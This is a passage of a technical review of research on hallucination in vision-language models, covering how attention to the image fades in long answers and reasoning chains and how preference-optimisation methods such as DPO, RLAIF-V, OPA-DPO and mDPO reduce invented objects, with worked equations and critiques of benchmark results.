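Zhao and colleagues applied this to three older models with 7 billion parameters and tracked the score across descriptions of 30 photographs. For LLaVA-1.5, the average fell from 0.39 in the first half of the description to 0.07 in the second. This means the image made a typical word about 48% more likely in the first half and 7% more likely in the second. For Shikra, the score fell from 1.13 to 0.41. InstructBLIP scored about zero throughout, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the design of its connector.

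This is clear evidence that the image has less effect on later words. However, the second run still includes everything the model has written so far, which it produced with the image as input. Once the description contains "two red mugs beside a closed laptop", much of the visual information is available as text, so the score will fall even if the model makes no mistakes.

The score was only weakly linked to hallucination. On 100 photographs, correct words scored 0.211 on average and invented objects 0.185, a tiny difference compared with the decline from 0.39 to 0.07. Such signals are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated word as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The score reached 0.574 on these photographs and 0.588 in a smaller test on 50.

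In the smaller test, Zhao and colleagues compared their score with two simpler signals, the model's uncertainty and its confidence, which got 0.380 and 0.401. They conclude that their score did better. But both signals were wrong more often than chance, so reversing them makes them useful. Reversed, they get 0.620 and 0.599, both slightly better than the new score.

The study also found that hallucinations cluster. On HallusionBench, more errors followed 133 of 454 initial errors (29%). With SAFE, the researchers' method for penalising words with low scores, more errors followed 83 of 457 (18%). On MMHal-Bench, the reported reduction of 18.2% comes from one case in 18 without the full method and one in 22 with it, which is too few cases to show an effect. Zhao and colleagues note that the measure shows that errors occur together, not that one causes the next. A difficult part of the image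 could produce several errors in a row.

SAFE had mixed results as a remedy for hallucination. It more than doubled the best competing score on MMHal-Bench, 3.55 against 1.69, but it made captions shorter. When corrected for length, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score was 0.60% per word with SAFE and 0.62% with the standard decoder.

### Does longer reasoning make it worse?

If long answers drift away from the image, models that write a long reasoning chain before answering should be especially prone to hallucination. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models, built by other groups from Qwen2.5-VL, with their base models at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reasoning models did worse than their bases at both sizes on five perception benchmarks (MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHal-Bench). In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in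 a picture of four.

The kind of training also seemed to matter. On four perception benchmarks, the base model scored highest, followed by models trained only with reinforcement learning, then models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples teaches a rigid style of reasoning, with extra steps that interfere with perception.

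The reasoning model also gave less attention to the image than its base model did, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the user's instruction. Its attention to the image fell further when its reasoning was made longer. In one case, the model answered a question about a grey wall correctly with reasoning of normal length, but incorrectly when made to reason for longer.

To study length more systematically, Liu and colleagues controlled it in three ways:

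- They set a fixed limit on the number of reasoning tokens.
- They stopped the model partway and added the word "Wait", so that it would continue.
- They changed its internal activations. They averaged the activations from long reasoning chains, subtracted the average from short ones, and added a small multiple of the difference, positive for longer reasoning and negative for shorter.

In tests of five models on six benchmarks, accuracy usually rose as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Mathematics questions benefited from longer chains, while perception questions did best with short or moderate ones. An empty reasoning section lowered accuracy on both. So these models need some reasoning even for perception questions, and removing it does not simply restore the base model's perception.

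I would not draw strong conclusions from the exact shape of the curve for the third method. Pushing a model's activations away from their normal values in either direction could damage its answers, which would also produce a peak in the middle. Models also tend to write longer chains for harder questions, so the difference between long and short chains may encode difficulty as well as length.

Liu and colleagues then built RH-Bench, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o marks the open answers, and an answer to an open perception question that scores below 3 out of 6 counts as a hallucination. A new measure, RH-AUC, summarises how reasoning and perception change together. The researchers test a model at several reasoning lengths, rescale its reasoning accuracy $R$ and perception accuracy $H$ to run from 0 to 1, sort the results by reasoning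 accuracy and calculate the area under the curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{R_{i+1} - R_i}{2}\,(H_{i+1} + H_i)$$

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R1-3B | RL only | 48.7% | 43.8% | 0.46 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | SFT + RL | 50.6% | 42.5% | 0.47 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | RL only | 52.8% | 45.6% | 0.53 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | SFT + RL | 55.7% | 44.2% | 0.46 |
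| ThinkLite-VL-7B | RL only | 63.3% | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | SFT + RL | 59.2% | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | RL only | 62.0% | 54.0% | 0.55 |
| MM-R1-7B | RL only | 60.3% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | RL only | 62.3% | 51.8% | 0.63 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models balance the two abilities better, and that training with reinforcement learning alone works better than two-stage training. The average scores support both conclusions, but there are exceptions. Ocean-R1-3B scores higher than two of the 7-billion-parameter models, and OpenVLThinker, which went through both training stages, scores higher than ThinkLite-VL, which had only reinforcement learning. Ocean-R1 provides the best evidence on size, because it lists the same amounts of training data for both versions and its score rises from 0.53 at 3 billion parameters to 0.63 at 7 billion. The amount of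 training data explains little of the variation in scores. R1-OneVision used 157,000 examples and scored 0.46, while MM-R1 used 6,000 and scored 0.57.

RH-AUC is also a strange measure. OpenVLThinker scores higher on it than ThinkLite-VL, although ThinkLite-VL is more accurate at both perception and reasoning. This may be due to the rescaling, since Liu and colleagues' description suggests that they scaled each model to its own best and worst results. If so, RH-AUC does not reflect a model's overall accuracy, and a model would score 0.5 whether its perception fell or rose in a straight line as its reasoning improved. I would rely on the accuracies instead.

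A more basic problem with the comparison of training methods is that the reasoning models came from different groups, which used different data and settings, so the models differed in more than training method. Liu and colleagues call their conclusions observational for this reason and note that all their models are derived from Qwen2.5-VL. A proper test would train the same base model several times and change only one factor, as later experiments with blank training images do.

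### Inventions from association

Ma, Suo and colleagues argue in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (March 2026) that fading attention to the image cannot be what sets reasoning models apart, because ordinary vision-language models lose attention to it too. They instead attribute hallucinations in reasoning models to "divergent thinking", steps where the model moves from what it sees to what that brings to mind. For example, a model might see two mugs, think of breakfast and go on to reason about toast that isn't in the image.

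Most of the analysis uses R1-Onevision-7B. Descriptions with more hallucination in the reasoning chain also had more in the final answer, with a correlation above 0.96. While the model wrote the answer, less than 4% of its combined attention to the image and the reasoning chain went to the image. GPT-5 labelled each reasoning step as normal or divergent, and three graduate students checked the labels. Divergent steps had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones.

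That ratio is hard to interpret. A step that goes beyond what the image shows is almost by definition more likely to be a hallucination, and an annotator who sees the model reasoning about toast that isn't in the image has good reason to call the step divergent.

Ma and colleagues also tried to intervene. They calculate how strongly each image token points to a given word, and then how widely that support is spread across the image. They call the spread "visual entropy". When it goes above a threshold, their method treats the step as divergent and lowers the probability of words with high visual entropy. They tested this on PixelReasoner-7B, using Object HalBench for hallucination and MathVista for visual mathematics:

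| Where the method intervenes | Descriptions with an invented object | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 22.0% | 62.6% |
| Normal steps only | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| All steps | 16.1% | 61.4% |
| Divergent steps only | 15.4% | 64.0% |

The lack of effect from intervening on normal steps is weaker support than it seems. The method defines normal steps as those where the chosen word has low visual entropy, and its penalty applies to words with high visual entropy, so there was hardly anything to change on those steps. Comparing intervention on all steps with intervention on divergent steps is fairer. That comparison shows only a small difference in hallucination, although targeting the divergent steps did avoid the loss in mathematics. Ma and colleagues also tried boosting attention to the image on the divergent steps, but this reduced the hallucination rate only to 19.6%, which suggests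 that a lack of attention is not the whole problem in these steps.

I doubt Ma and colleagues' claim that divergent thinking is unique to reasoning models. Zheng and colleagues saw something very similar in ordinary models, which added likely objects to a description once they had mentioned the real ones. Both accounts are also compatible with fading attention, because relying on associations and using less of the image reinforce each other.

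### Do newer models have the same problem?

Reasoning models often write sentences like "let me check the figure again". The best test of whether newer models do so is *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Shi and colleagues let a model reason about one image, secretly swapped it for a very similar one with a different correct answer, added such a sentence and let the model continue. A model that looked again would notice the difference. The study covered 15 open models and 800 pairs of images, mostly diagrams and charts, and compared "thinking" versions, trained for long reasoning, with ordinary "instruct" versions.

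| Model | Version | Accuracy on the second image alone | Accuracy after the swap | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Instruct | 79.6% | 61.8% | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Thinking | 84.9% | 36.6% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 54.6 |

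The thinking versions lost more in every family. Size did not help them, an apparent contradiction of Liu and colleagues, who measured something different. The three thinking models in the table ended between 34% and 37% after the swap, so the largest one fell further mostly because it started higher.

Shi and colleagues varied how much of the original reasoning they kept while holding the model and the question fixed. Accuracy fell steadily as they kept more, from 88.8% with none to 34.1% with all of it for the largest thinking model. Length cannot be the only cause, because accuracy recovered to 85.4% when a new user message asked the same model to check the image again, with all the earlier reasoning still in place.

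Shi and colleagues also doubled the attention weights on the image while the model continued its answer. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the instruct version. This is the strongest causal evidence for the attention account. But doubling the weights recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and the test was unusual because the model's own text contradicted the image. Without a swap, the thinking versions were more accurate than the instruct versions, so the experiment does not show that they misread ordinary pictures more often. The gap between the two versions also depends on the setup. When the swap came at a point where the model had written a checking phrase on its own, both versions of Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 35%.

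Other work on Qwen3-VL supports this. *When Prompts Become Pixels* (2026) reports an experiment that moved mathematics questions from typed text into the image. The thinking version of the 4-billion-parameter model beat the instruct version by 60.0% to 51.6% on typed questions, but fell slightly behind, at 32.6% to 34.8%, when the models had to read the questions from the image. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that longer reasoning chains predicted hallucination in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with an AUROC of 0.776, though this may be because the model writes more when a question is hard. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that models reconsider what they see less often as a reasoning chain goes on, while their checks on their own logic peak around the middle.

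A falling share of attention to the image could be just another measure of length. *Don't Blink* (2026) tested this by using both to predict which answers were wrong. The two were related, but attention still helped predict wrong answers after controlling for length. It was the stronger predictor in only 10 of 18 tests.

There is much less evidence about frontier models. Shi and colleagues could not test closed models, because outsiders cannot swap an image in the middle of an answer. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking. Thinking reduced errors on "perceptual" questions, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. It increased errors on questions about cause and effect, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. A careful reader could find the answers to the perceptual questions in the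 supplied context, so this result may not carry over to photographs.

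## How does preference optimisation reduce hallucination?

Preference optimisation trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same question about the same image. For the photograph of the kitchen table, the chosen answer might be "Two red mugs stand beside a closed laptop", and the rejected answer might add "and a spoon". The pair marks the spoon as a mistake, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer alone would not.

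Most of this work uses DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced for text models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For a vision-language model, the image becomes part of the prompt.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose a function $r(x, v, y)$, the reward, scores how good the answer $y$ is for the question $x$ and the image $v$. Training should raise the average reward, but it should also keep the model close to where it started, because a model that moves too far can find strange answers that happen to score well. The objective contains both aims:

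$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, v, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x, v) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and the first term is its average reward over the answers it generates. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that difference.

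The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, v) = \frac{1}{Z(x, v)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, v, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x, v)$. $Z(x, v)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose the reference model gives the correct description a probability of 40% and the one with the spoon 60%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best model gives the correct description 64% when $\beta = 1$ and 83% when $\beta = 0.5$.

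Substituting the formula into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x, v) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so $\pi = \pi^*$ is the optimum.

Nobody can compute $Z$ in practice, because it sums over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

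$$r(x, v, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)} + \beta \log Z(x, v)$$

The training data contain choices between answers, not rewards. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, connects the two. It says that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, v, y_w) - r(x, v, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

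The chosen answer is $y_w$ (it wins) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (it loses). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Both answers belong to the same question and image, so $\beta \log Z$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and to penalise it when it gives the recorded choice a low probability:

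$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, v) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)$$

The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive if the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less likely. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. For each pair, it uses only the probabilities that two models assign to two fixed answers, so it needs no separate reward model and no newly generated answers. All four probabilities are conditioned on the same image, so the loss doesn't force the model to use the image. A later section discusses this weakness.

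### One update

Suppose that partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is +2.0 for the chosen answer and −3.0 for the rejected answer. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2.0 + 3.0) = 0.5, so the implied preference is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. At the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero, the preference was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

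The gradient shows which way the next step moves the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, v) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, v)\big]$$

The step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, both with the weight 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. If the model had the order wrong, with a margin of −0.5, the weight would be 0.062, so pairs that the model already orders correctly get less weight. Where the two answers begin with the same words, the two changes cancel exactly, and training acts only from the first difference onwards. It therefore helps to build pairs that differ only in the hallucination.

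The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1.0 for the chosen answer and −6.0 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.47, although the chosen answer would then be only 37% as likely as before. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the chosen answers became less likely during training, and reports the same problem in its own models, along with worse benchmark results. Its method adds a term to the loss that penalises the model when the probability of a chosen answer falls below its original value.

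### The earlier route through a reward model

Before DPO became the usual choice, Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF with an explicit reward model. Crowdworkers compared about 10,000 pairs of answers and chose the answer in each pair that better matched the image. The reward model learned to predict their choices, using extra text descriptions of the image to help it check facts. Sun and colleagues then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the vision-language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

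Results for LLaVA-RLHF were mixed. When human annotators checked 146 answers for the RLHF-V study, they found errors in 72.6% of those from LLaVA-RLHF and 80.8% of those from the original LLaVA. Yang and colleagues later tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF on AMBER, a benchmark with 1,004 images and detailed object labels. Hallucinations appeared in 46.6% of its descriptions, compared with 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two comparisons do not necessarily conflict, because LLaVA-1.5 is a stronger model than the original LLaVA.

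### Asking people to correct the answer

Ranking two long answers is difficult when each has its own mistakes. For RLHF-V (2023), Yu and colleagues instead asked annotators to rewrite the wrong parts of a single answer, so the original and corrected versions form a pair that differs in little else. The 1,400 answers came from Muffin, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The loss was a version of DPO that gave tokens in the corrected passages five times the weight of other tokens.

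The share of descriptions with an invented object on Object HalBench fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. For errors of every kind, as marked by human annotators, the share of faulty answers fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. (The 34.8% reduction that the abstract advertises is for object errors in this human evaluation. For errors of any kind, the reduction is 26%.)

Preference training accounts for only half of that overall fall. Yu and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a large set of image questions with short human answers, and this step alone brought the rate down to 65.1%. It did not reduce errors about objects and positions, which fell only with the preference pairs. The extra weight on corrected passages made little difference. Ordinary DPO, which lacks it, reached 57.5%, or about three more faulty answers out of 146 than the weighted version.

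Human correction is slow and expensive, and the corrections reflect the mistakes of the model that wrote the original answers, so they are less useful for training a model that makes different mistakes.

### Asking another model to judge

*Silkie* (2023) replaced the annotators with GPT-4V, which rated answers that 12 models had written to 80,000 prompts. GPT-4V had itself written more than a third of those answers. To rate helpfulness, it followed a guide and assessed whether an answer offered "valuable insights, additional context, or relevant information", which an elaborate answer can do even if one of its details is wrong. The two answers in a pair often came from different models, and differed in style as well as accuracy. Yang and colleagues quote figures for Silkie and the model it started from, Qwen-VL-Chat. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell slightly,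 from 31.0% to 29.0%, while the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell more, from 36% to 25.3%.

Much of the RLHF-V team then looked for a way to use open models as judges. For *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on its own answers, with LLaVA-NeXT, an open model of 34 billion parameters, as the judge:

1. The model answers the same question several times with different random seeds, so that the answers share a style and differ mainly in content.
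2. A language model splits each answer into single claims, such as "there is a spoon on the table", and turns each claim into a yes/no question.
3. The judge looks at the image and answers each question. An answer loses one point for every claim that the judge thinks is more likely false than true.
4. The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one. The researchers drop pairs whose chosen answer is too short, until the average difference in length is less than one word.
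5. After a round of DPO on 4,000 instructions, the improved model writes new answers and the process starts again, for four rounds in all.

On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, and the share of answers in which people marked errors fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. Both final rates were lower than those of the model used as the judge, which were 12.6% and 53.4%. As with RLHF-V, invented objects fell much more steeply than errors in general.

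The weakness of this design is that both answers come from the same flawed model. If both mention the spoon, the model can't learn from the pair whether there is one. Yang and colleagues say this is why the method needs so many pairs and several rounds.

### Writing the mistakes on purpose

The third way is to start from a good answer and damage it. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced POVID, which uses 17,000 answers from LLaVA's supervised training data as the chosen answers and has GPT-4V insert plausible errors, such as a wrong colour or a false inference, to make the rejected ones. It also creates errors by adding noise to the image and letting the model fill in words for what it can no longer see.

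These pairs are easy to produce, but the model may never have made the mistakes that GPT-4V invents. DPO then makes unlikely sentences even less likely without correcting the model's real errors. The chosen answers can also contain hallucinations. Yu and colleagues note in the RLHF-V study that ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote most data of this kind from text annotations, without seeing the picture, and introduced hallucinations of their own. In Yang and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, POVID reduced the AMBER hallucination rate only from 34.7% to 34.3%.

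Two later methods generate rejected answers by putting the model in conditions that induce errors. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* builds about 22,000 preference pairs around three suspected causes of hallucination. For the rejected answers, the model either sees only the image tokens it attends to least, extends a long description after the last two sentences have been cut, or answers a question that opens with a false statement about the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 35.1% to 15.8%, while its F1 on POPE's yes/no questions rose only from 86.1 to 86.8.

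*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* describes a way to create rejected answers without a judge or a stronger model. The method hides nearly all the image tokens and has the model complete sentences from a correct answer. These completions come mostly from the model's language prior, so the rejected answer shows what the model would say without the image. A separate program compares the two answers and has the model try again if the difference is trivial.

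### Does the model have to write its own pairs?

Yang and colleagues argue that the methods above differ so much because of who wrote the answers. They call an answer "on-policy" if the model in training would be reasonably likely to write it, and "off-policy" if it would almost never do so. They claim that DPO can never learn a strictly off-policy answer, because giving it a non-negligible probability would make the KL divergence enormous.

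Preference optimisation with a KL penalty can make a very unlikely answer likely, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. An answer's probability could rise from one in ten billion to 50% at a KL divergence of about 11, which is a penalty of 1.1 units of reward when $\beta$ is 0.1. A long answer also has a tiny probability even when the model generated it. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about two in ten billion.

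Their argument about the gradient is more convincing. Suppose training raises the probability of a chosen answer from one in a billion to one in ten thousand and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. The log-ratio is 11.5, the implied preference is 76%, and the pair's weight in the gradient has already halved. The loss has fallen sharply, but the model will still almost never write the answer.

In a test on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily corrected, ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability of the corrected versions. OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment) addresses this by adding a supervised step before DPO, in which the model learns to imitate the corrected answers and a set of reference answers. The resulting model becomes the reference model for DPO, which then works with answers that this model might actually write. The DPO stage also includes comparisons between the original image and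 a damaged one.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Examples | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| POVID | 17,000 | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| Supervised step of OPA-DPO only | 4,800 | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| OPA-DPO without the supervised step | 4,800 | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Full OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 11.6% | 47.9% |

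Yang and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves, which makes the figures easier to compare than results from separate papers. Each half of OPA-DPO alone removes about a third of the hallucinations, and the two together remove two thirds. Only the preference half reduces coverage, the number of real objects that the model mentions. On POPE's adversarial questions, the fully trained model's yes answers were correct more often (95.6%, up from 89.1%), but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered yes less often. Some of the improvement therefore comes from caution. However, coverage fell much less than hallucinations did, so mentioning fewer things cannot explain most of the improvement.

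The comparison doesn't prove that on-policy data caused the difference, because the full method also includes an extra round of training on good answers, which could help for other reasons. The small number of examples is also a little mislading. The reference answers are the chosen answers from RLAIF-V's dataset, so an earlier model and judge had already selected them.

The RLAIF-V paper reports a more direct test. Replacing the model's own chosen answers with human-written ones raised Object HalBench hallucinations from 10.1% to 25.7% of descriptions, although the human answers were more accurate. But the same paper reports that preference pairs from OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, reduced hallucination in four other models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. Pairs from another model probably work best when the two models write in a similar way and make similar mistakes.

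### How much depends on the data?

The Apple researchers compared three datasets by training the same model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. GPT-4o, given the image, then scored the answers to MMHal-Bench from 0 to 6.

| Pairs | MMHal-Bench score | Quality of open answers (LLaVA-Bench) | Real objects mentioned (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| Silkie's, ranked by GPT-4V | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
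| POVID's, with inserted errors | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
| RLHF-V's, with human corrections | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |

Human corrections reduced hallucination the most, but they made the answers less useful and less complete. The two cheaper datasets reduced it less, without these drawbacks. POVID did better here than in Yang and colleagues' test, which used a different starting model and different benchmarks.

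In a further experiment, the researchers kept Silkie's best answers and replaced the rejected ones with copies of the best answers that had errors inserted. The MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.00 to 3.33, which supports the idea that the two answers in a pair should differ in little except the error. Using GPT-4V's answers as the chosen ones worked no better than using answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained. The inserted errors have to be believable, because the trained models got worse when a reader could spot the errors without looking at the picture.

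The choice of algorithm mattered less. With POVID's full dataset, DPO scored 3.07, PPO with a reward model scored 3.09, and two alternative losses for preference pairs, IPO and SLiC, scored 3.11 and 3.15. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. A variant in which the model wrote new answers during training and a larger model ranked them scored 2.94, but it improved the quality of open answers, which POVID's fixed pairs had slightly lowered. Mixing the two kinds of pair kept most of the benchmark gain from the fixed pairs and most of the improvement in open answers.

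### When the judge misreads the picture

Whoever labels the preference pairs determines what the model learns. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so a pair with reversed labels cancels a correct one. If 97% of the labels are correct, 94% of the intended training signal remains, but only a third remains if two thirds are correct.

The RLAIF-V paper tested nearly the same two cases, using LLaVA-NeXT as the judge. People agreed with 96.7% of the model's choices when it judged answers claim by claim, and with 66.7% when it gave each answer a single overall grade. Both rates are inflated because a tie between two answers counted as agreement. Training on the overall grades barely reduced hallucination, with 53.1% of the trained model's descriptions containing an invented object, compared with 54.5% before training. Training on the claim-by-claim labels reduced the share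 to 20.6%.

This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. Errors it shares with the model are worse, because more pairs would reinforce them. If the judge also takes the reflection on the table for a spoon, it will accept the spoon every time and may mark down the answers that deny it. This risk is highest when a model judges itself, yet OmniLMM judged its own answers claim by claim, and this reduced the share in which humans found errors from 52.7% to 35.6%. Checking one claim is apparently easier for a model than writing a whole description without a mistake. When Apple's researchers instead had LLaVA-1.6-7B choose between its own complete answers, its MMHal-Bench score barely changed, at 2.72 against 2.75.

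A trained reward model can fail by learning a shortcut from its training data. The Apple researchers trained one, based on LLaVA-1.5-7B, on POVID's pairs. It picked the right answer in 99% of new pairs from POVID but only 24% of RLHF-V's pairs. A reward model trained on RLHF-V's pairs scored 86% on pairs from the same source and 12% on POVID's. Guessing would score about 50%. The edited answer is always the bad one in POVID and always the good one in RLHF-V, so the researchers suspect that each reward model had learned to recognise edited text. When they used the POVID reward model for reinforcement learning, the trained model's answers collapsed. DPO trains on the same comparisons and could pick up the same shortcut.

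These measurements date from 2024, and newer judges are probably more accurate, but they can still hallucinate. In the Stanford study of missing images, frontier models from 2025, including GPT-5, confidently described images they had never received. If an image fails to load while such a model is labelling pairs, the model may grade the answers anyway, and its labels will look like all the others.

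## Why can preference optimisation ignore the image, and what corrects it?

DPO can teach a vision-language model to prefer the better of two answers without teaching it to use the image. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed this by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 of Silkie's preference pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHal-Bench, the original model scored 2.11 out of 6 and the version trained with images scored 2.28. The version trained without images did about as well or slightly better.

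The images therefore added nothing measurable to what this model learned from DPO. But DPO had achieved very little, with a gain of only 0.17 points on 96 questions, and on Object HalBench the share of descriptions with an invented object rose slightly, from 43.0% to 44.3%. Removing the images might have done more harm in a run where DPO worked well. Silkie's pairs also make the images unusually easy to do without, because the two answers often differ in style. The experiment also tested only the effect of images during training, so it doesn't show that a model trained with DPO ignores the image when it answers a question.

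*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by comparing the probabilities of accurate and hallucinated answers before and after training. DPO widened the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.44 when the model had the image and by 0.53 when it had only the text, so the model's new preference for accurate answers did not depend on seeing the image.

### How the loss can fall without the image

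Let $\ell(y, v)$ stand for the log-ratio from the previous section:

$$\ell(y, v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)}$$

DPO only trains the model to make $\ell$ higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. If the rejected answers in a dataset often end by mentioning a small extra object, like the spoon on the kitchen table, the model can learn to make such endings less likely for every picture, including pictures with a spoon.

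Suppose the log-ratio is +2.0 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one, whatever the image. In a 100-token answer, a log-ratio of −40 only requires each token to become about a third less likely on average. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 4.2 and the loss is 0.015, so DPO has almost nothing left to correct. Yet the training has added no visual grounding. It has mainly made the model less likely to use certain phrases.

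Differences in style, length or editing can all give the answer away, as they apparently did for the reward models that Apple's researchers trained.

### Comparing images as well as answers

mDPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a comparison in which the wording cannot help. The answer stays the same and the image changes. The preferred image is the original, $v$, and the rejected one, $\tilde v$, is a random crop of less than 20% of it:

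$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell(y_w, v) - \beta\, \ell(y_w, \tilde v)\big)$$

In the example above, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2.0 with both the full picture and the crop. The margin is therefore 0.1 × (2.0 − 2.0) = 0 and the loss is 0.69, the same as at the start of training. The gradient of this term still has a weight of 0.05, while the weight for the DPO term has dropped to 0.0015. The loss falls only if the answer becomes less likely with the crop than with the full picture. If the log-ratio for the crop dropped to −8.0, the margin would be 1.0 and the loss 0.31.

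Like DPO, the image term depends only on a difference, so the model could satisfy it by making the good answer less likely with both images. mDPO therefore adds an anchor, with $\delta$ normally set to zero, and trains on the sum of all three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell(y_w, v) - \delta\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

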